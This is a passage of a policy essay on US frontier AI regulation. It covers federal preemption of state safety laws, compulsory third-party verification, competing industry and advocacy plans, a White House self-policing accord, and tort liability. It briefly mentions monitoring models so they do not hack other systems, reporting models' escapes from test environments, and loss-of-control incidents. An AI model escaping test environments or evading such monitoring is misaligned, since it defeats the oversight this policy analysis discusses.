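| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Probably displaced |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Probably kept |
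| General consumer-protection and nuisance law | Kept |
| A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Unclear |

The last row is surprising because the bill could displace the mild state laws and leave room for a severe one. The three subjects are all ways of giving information to somebody, so a state ban on dangerous releases, like the one in New York's 2025 text, would not obviously regulate any of them. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and courts can find an implied conflict even where Congress has written an express preemption clause. But it would be better for Congress to decide this than to leave it to a judge.

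The word "new" is also ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes no new obligations. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, as does the ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, but courts give a statute's text more weight than a summary. Listing the displaced laws by name would remove the doubt.

The timing also leaves a gap. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apparently take effect when the President signed the bill. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year later, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. For some months, a developer might have no duty to report a loss of control to anyone.

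Section 9 also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill regulates only developers above the computing threshold. If someone built a dangerous model with less computing power, states could not require its developer to publish a risk assessment, and the federal law would not require one.

The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development generally, but only for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Saxena reports that it would have applied to California's law on publishing summaries of training data, for example. Section 9 is narrower than the draft but has no expiry date.

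### Whether California's suit would survive

California's case against OpenAI would probably survive section 9. The bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, and the state is suing under consumer-protection and nuisance laws that apply to every business. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008). Federal law barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, but the Court let smokers sue over "light" cigarettes because their claims relied on a general duty not to deceive.

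OpenAI would have a better argument against a court order telling it how to monitor its agents, since that part of the remedy would look much like a new obligation on a developer. The state could reply that the order enforces a general law, which the bill allows, but the order might still conflict with federal rules on safety frameworks. A penalty for past deception would not create that conflict. California could also no longer use a breach of SB 53 as its "unlawful" business practice, because that would indirectly enforce the displaced law.

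Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI might be the safest basis for state enforcement. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court let customers enforce an airline's own promises even though federal law barred states from regulating its services. The Court reasoned that the airline had imposed those obligations on itself.

### The November revision and Anthropic's draft

Trahan's reworked bill would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, leaving states free to set stricter rules, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The revision would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

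Congress should require courts to compare state and federal laws clause by clause, not as whole statutes. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but its ban on false statements is broader. Under a clause-by-clause comparison, California would lose its deadline and keep its ban. If judges compared whole statutes, the result would depend on how much weight they gave each clause, which nobody could predict.

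Developers have reason to dislike a floor, because it would leave in place the stricter state laws, which are the ones that cost them money. It would displace only weaker state laws, which developers could usually obey just by obeying the federal one, so they would save little more than paperwork. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are the same three subjects as in section 9, so Anthropic's draft seems closer to the July text than to Trahan's revision.

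### Federal action without Congress

President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without a new statute. His December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, quotes a critic of an earlier draft order who objected that the Justice Department would have to argue preemption even though Congress had not acted. The department could instead argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme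 Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. Like the pork law, SB 53 applies equally to Californian and out-of-state companies.

The funding threat has a different weakness. Congress must clearly state any conditions it attaches to federal money, and it created the broadband fund to pay for internet connections. A state that had already planned its network could argue that nobody had told it the money depended on its AI laws.

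Broadband Breakfast wrote in June 2026 that the administration's push had "stalled in the courts". That phrase does not establish that a court had ruled against the order, since the opposition the article described included a threat to sue from Colorado's attorney general and objections from the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia. Illinois still enacted SB 315 seven months after the order.

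### After the 2026 elections

Congress had rejected broad preemption even before Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats retook the House, their own AI framework would probably replace the bipartisan deal as the basis for a federal law.

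The results make the July version of section 9 less likely to pass but do not guarantee Trahan's floor. Trump wants "one Federal Standard" and could veto a bill that leaves the stricter state laws in place. Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Congress may well pass nothing, which would leave the three state laws in force.

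The elections may therefore matter more in the states. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A new attorney general can sue a developer under existing consumer law without waiting for the legislature. But Republican attorneys general in Florida and Alabama had already taken action against OpenAI, so the change of party matters less than it might seem.

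### One national rule or state experiment

Supporters of a single national rule say that companies cannot follow fifty different ones. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, warned that a patchwork of state laws would make America fall behind China. So far there is little sign of such a patchwork in frontier safety. Three states have frontier safety laws, which are nearly identical and apply to companies that can afford lawyers. The argument will get stronger if more states act and their laws diverge. For example, CSIS notes that a Michigan bill would require outside evaluation, while a Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

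Washington has more convincing reasons to act. A dangerous model is available in every state at once, and no state has the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons. The Institute for Law & AI also wants Congress to replace the government's use of legally questionable powers that give affected companies no due process. These are good reasons for a federal law, but not for making states repeal theirs, because a federal agency can receive incident reports whether or not California does too.

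Supporters of state regulation point partly to Congress's inaction. In June 2026, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, warning that a freeze would hamper them while AI advanced quickly. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled.

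States can also test policies before the whole country adopts them. CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy" and observes that their strictest proposals failed while more modest ones became law. That record shows which bills can pass, but not yet which ones improve safety. Illinois may provide better evidence because it will require audits starting in 2028, while California and New York require none. If Congress preempted the Illinois law in 2027, before the audits began, nobody would learn what problems they could find.

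A federal floor would let states keep experimenting, and it need not require developers to file the same report in all fifty. SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Congress could do the same nationally by creating one report that satisfies every state, while leaving states free to ask for audits or sue developers that lie.

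## The case for and against compulsory verification

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compulsory checks would cover, seem to think the checks are worth having. In June 2026, all three published plans for federal rules that included outside checks. President Trump, the most prominent opponent, has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

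### Why developers should not grade their own work

Anthropic writes in its June plan that "self-assessment is not enough." ARI goes further and argues that a standard a company sets for itself does not count as a standard.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of letting a company check its own product. American regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the flight-control software involved. But the government had also approved the aircraft, so compulsory verification can fail too if officials rely on the company's account.

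### Buyers, bystanders and rivals

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to explain how careful sellers lose out when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose customers would pay $100 for access to a safe model and $60 for a careless one, but cannot tell them apart. If half the models are safe, customers will pay about $80. A careful company with costs of $90 then has to spend less on safety or leave the market.

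The benefit of a public grade is uncertain. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho, the Stanford professor who commented on California's suit, re-examined the data with two colleagues and found that a salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison and that the grades had no clear effect on illness.

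Buyers' lack of information is also a weak reason to make verification compulsory. A careful company could volunteer for a respected audit, and customers could be warier of rivals that refused. If buyers' lack of information were the only problem, an opt-in scheme like Dean Ball's might be enough.

The better reason for compulsory verification is that a model can harm people who never bought it. A bank choosing a model for its call centre gains almost nothing by paying more for one that refuses to help with biological weapons, so it might buy the cheaper one even if it knew exactly how dangerous each model was.

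Developers also find it hard to slow down alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow development, according to CNA. Suppose an extra month of testing would save each of two companies $200 million by preventing accidents, but a company that waits alone would lose $300 million in sales to the other. Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if a law made them wait.

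The companies could agree to wait, but competitors who jointly delay their products risk an antitrust suit. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, asks for "legal certainty" when developers collaborate on safety. In a critique with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reads this as a request for an antitrust safe harbour, and warns that rivals could use such an exemption to coordinate release rules and raise barriers to newcomers. A test required by law carries less risk of a lawsuit or collusion, because a public body decides how long everyone waits.

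A check before public release would still let companies race inside their own laboratories. ARI would apply its standards to internal use as well. Developers would also have to report quarterly on how far they had automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days of discovering it.

### Cost, delay and small companies

The direct costs look affordable. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). That is about $20 million a year for each of the roughly five frontier developers Khan counts, well above the several million dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the most thorough audits. But CAISI would also have had to use the money to license verifiers and monitor foreign competitors.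 Khan expects scarce experts to strain the budget more than computing would.

Audit costs fall more heavily on smaller companies. A $1 million audit would equal 1% of yearly training spending for a company at the $100 million threshold in ARI's plan. For a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, it would be about 0.03% of yearly AI spending. Khan compares the requirement to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to become a frontier developer.

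European privacy law shows the harm compulsory rules can do. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. But the privacy law applied to almost everyone, including hobbyists. Anthropic's plan would exempt any developer that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion a year on AI research. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) gives newcomers less protection, because its rules would cover anyone who had developed a frontier model, regardless of revenue or spending.

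Inspections can also improve safety without seriously harming businesses. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable effect on jobs or sales. However, those inspectors knew to look for hazards such as unguarded machines, and AI inspectors don't yet have an equally clear idea of what to look for.

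Delays from compulsory audits may cost developers more than the audits themselves. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Slow reviews can therefore do great harm, but a regulator can speed them up by hiring enough staff.

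To deal with delays, OpenAI proposes letting a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI does not finish its evaluation by a deadline. Khan objects that the check would then be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. That seems right, provided the law also limits the number of extensions. Otherwise an understaffed agency could block a model indefinitely.

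### Losing ground to China

Opponents of regulation worry that American companies will wait for inspectors while Chinese ones catch up. Google's plan likewise calls for balancing safety against "speed to market in a global race".

If every American release had to wait a month for testing, the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated would fall to about seven months. The delays would not add up across releases, because a developer could build its next model while officials tested the last one. The lead would shrink more if the tests kept getting longer, or if the law stopped developers from using untested models in their own research.

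Chinese companies face government checks too. Since 2023, they have had to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, although the rules mostly concern political content. Verification could also protect the American lead if it covered security, because a thief who copied a model's weights could erase that eight-month lead overnight. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to maintain a security program and test their own defences.

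### Standards before the science

OpenAI says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, may become the most important frontier safety issue of the decade, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Khan makes the same complaint about measuring loss of control, and points out that even reporting rules can stall over definitions. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and by June 2026 the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

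A bad standard can also be worse than none if companies design their products to pass it. European officials used a fixed laboratory test to approve diesel cars, and Volkswagen wrote software to recognise it. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that, on the road, modern diesel cars emitted an average of about seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Google would therefore start with "procedural" audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks, and add technical standards later. This is a sensible first step, but a law could also require developers today to keep complete test logs, report every escape from a test environment and let an outsider repeat a sample of their tests. None of these requirements depends on an agreed measure of self-improvement. Waiting for better science also doesn't postpone release decisions, which developers keep making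 with the science they have.

ARI proposes that the regulator revise its standards regularly and that the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. The regulator could relax a technical rule as the science improved, but could never accept a lower safety margin than before. This would prevent companies from weakening the standards through lobbying. To apply the limit, the regulator would have to measure the safety margin under the old and new rules, and nobody can do that yet for loss of control.

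### Four plans for a federal law

Google's plan centres on a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Its board would include industry representatives and independent directors. Google based the idea partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers.

The Anthropic row follows its June plan. The company's October draft bill is narrower.

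| Plan | Who checks | Against what standard | Who can stop a release | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI before release, plus a yearly private audit and assessors certified by CAISI | CAISI's future methods for evaluations; safety requirements, including the company's own framework, for audits | Nobody; CAISI only recommends | Displaced where it covers the same frontier risks |
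| Anthropic | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | The evaluator's own view of four catastrophic risks | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chooses | Kept unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strictest proposals; then displaced narrowly |
| Google | Professional auditors reporting to the FARO | The company's own framework at first, FARO standards later | Not specified | Washington takes the lead; no preemption clause |
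| ARI | Government examiners, with private verifiers helping later | Federal minimum standards | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Stricter state laws kept |

Google's plan is the most lenient toward companies. Before an auditor's report became final, a developer could respond to the findings with a plan to fix the problems. The final report would then go to the FARO in confidence. This gives engineers a reason to be frank with the auditor, but customers might never learn that a company had failed its audit.

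Anthropic would have the evaluator state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. This would be more useful to an outsider than a certificate because it would show what the evaluator and developer disagreed about.

ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists. Private firms could later take over some compliance audits, but the government would always judge whether a company's protections were adequate. The FRONTIER Act instead gives that judgement to a private IVO. ARI's plan is better for the first few years because there are only about five companies to examine. Khan also thinks government examiners could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

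Khan mainly criticizes OpenAI's plan for specifying preemption much more fully than the measurements the rest of the plan depends on. Congress could displace the state laws in a single sentence, but developing evaluation methods and training assessors would take years. The plan could therefore leave a much longer gap between state and federal duties than the FRONTIER Act would.

OpenAI's plan partly answers this by calling for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But a framework could count as in place on the day the President signs the law, long before CAISI can test anything. Congress could fix this by displacing each state duty only once its federal replacement is working.

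The same bargain has divided people who otherwise like the federal proposals. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall as written. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Outside the safety groups, Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

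### When regulated companies draft the rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. OpenAI's approach gives some grounds for suspecting the same. It took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, then asked Congress to build on the state laws and displace them, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presents this as states and Washington moving toward a common standard. Such a standard would also spare OpenAI from stricter state laws later.

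Anthropic's position changed between its public plan and its private draft. In June it wrote that Congress should not preempt state law without a rigorous federal regime. It also listed random assignment and pooled funding as ways to keep evaluators independent, and suggested that an agency might seek to ban new releases by a company that skipped a required evaluation. The October draft would override several kinds of state rule and let companies pay their evaluators directly, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. It would allow a halt only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic says the draft represents its June proposals, and court approval was one of the June options, but requiring imminent risk is still a large retreat from the June plan.

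Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft AI safety bill after it leaked, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The criticism had an effect because the leak let people read about the proposal. Lawmakers who receive a company's draft should publish it before they use it.

A proposal can be sound even if it serves the company that wrote it. The companies know more about their models than legislators do, and some of their ideas would cost them money, such as Anthropic's proposed penalties tied to global revenue. Mowshowitz, who attacked Anthropic's October draft, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's plan far exceeded his expectations. It helps to check what each clause would make the company proposing it give up. Under OpenAI's plan, a government evaluation would take some time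 but could not block a release.

The companies' influence over technical measurements may matter more than their influence over the statute. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of self-improvement with developers, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines those measures decides in practice what counts as dangerous. Voters and journalists will notice a weak clause in a bill much sooner than a benchmark that no existing model can fail. CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but it could publish its methods, have independent scientists test them and leave the final decision to its own staff.

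### Self-policing under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to.

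1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to an official. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's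 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines for more than two months. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they may at first have little to audit against except each company's existing promises. A federal task force on AI was also due to report within 120 days of Trump's October 4 announcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which would be around February 1.

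A company that quietly ignored the accord would probably not be breaking any law. But if it announced an audit that never happened, the FTC or a state could sue it for deception. The FTC has brought such cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy programs. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce.

Self-policing has a mixed record in other industries. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies created a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the program's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The program had no outside audits or serious penalties at the time.

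By most accounts, nuclear operators did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute whose experts inspect each member's plants. But the government could close a dangerous plant, and the operators' insurer required them to belong to the institute. The AI accord has outside auditors, which is an improvement on the early chemical program, but a company that fails its audit faces neither closure by the government nor pressure from an insurer.

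### Liability and insurance

Supporters of tort liability would let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. Officials would not have to know the right safety standard in advance, and companies would have no regulator to lobby.

This works for ordinary accidents, but Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why it fails when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Take the earlier example of a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, a loss of $1.3 trillion. A filter that halved that risk would save society about $650 million a year on average. But if the developer could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, the filter would reduce its expected payments by only

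0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

If the filter costs $100 million a year, the threat of a lawsuit will not persuade the company to install it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a solution to this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe. If the developer in the example could expect 100 such incidents for every catastrophe, courts would award $12 billion for each incident, a hundredth of the $1.2 trillion the developer could never pay. It could pay $12 billion, so it would have a reason to install the filter.

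A court would struggle to apply this proposal because it would have to estimate how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. A $12 billion award would therefore be hard to justify for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which did little direct damage, even if the court gave some weight to the harm that might have followed.

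Insurers can make an industry safer when accidents are frequent enough to study. Hartford Steam Boiler inspected the boilers it insured in the 19th century, when many boilers exploded every year. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The government could require cover anyway, as it does for nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, which would cover just over 1% of the loss in the example.

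An insurer that took on more of the risk would want to inspect the developer's tests and safeguards, so it would need verifiers too. Victims would need reliable records to prove a particular model had caused their loss. Liability is therefore more useful alongside verification than instead of it. Anthropic and ARI say complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits, and OpenAI opposes any "blanket" protection. Khan points out that OpenAI doesn't say how careful a company would have to be, or whether obeying the federal rules would count in its favour.

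### Where the two sides part

People now disagree more about how likely a catastrophe is than about the principle of outside checks, since even the White House accord calls for external auditors. Suppose a compulsory check delays a release by a month and costs the developer $333 million, as in the earlier example of a new model that raises a company's revenue by 10%. The check is worth it if it has more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing the $1.3 trillion attack. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 100 will find the delay trivial, while someone who puts it at 1 in a million will think it a waste. Counting customers' losses from the delay would raise the threshold, but probably by much less than the gap between those two estimates.

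OpenAI and ARI also disagree about what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI would let a developer release a model if officials have not finished evaluating it by the deadline. ARI would stop development or deployment if officials and the developer disagree about whether a protection is adequate, until they resolve the dispute. Better tests would make such cases rarer, but legislators writing a law now have to choose who bears the risk in the meantime.

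The last disagreement is about whom to trust with the power to suspend a model. People who mainly fear a reckless developer will want an official who can act the same day, while those who remember the unexplained June order against Anthropic may want a judge to approve each suspension first, even if a dangerous model stays online a little longer.
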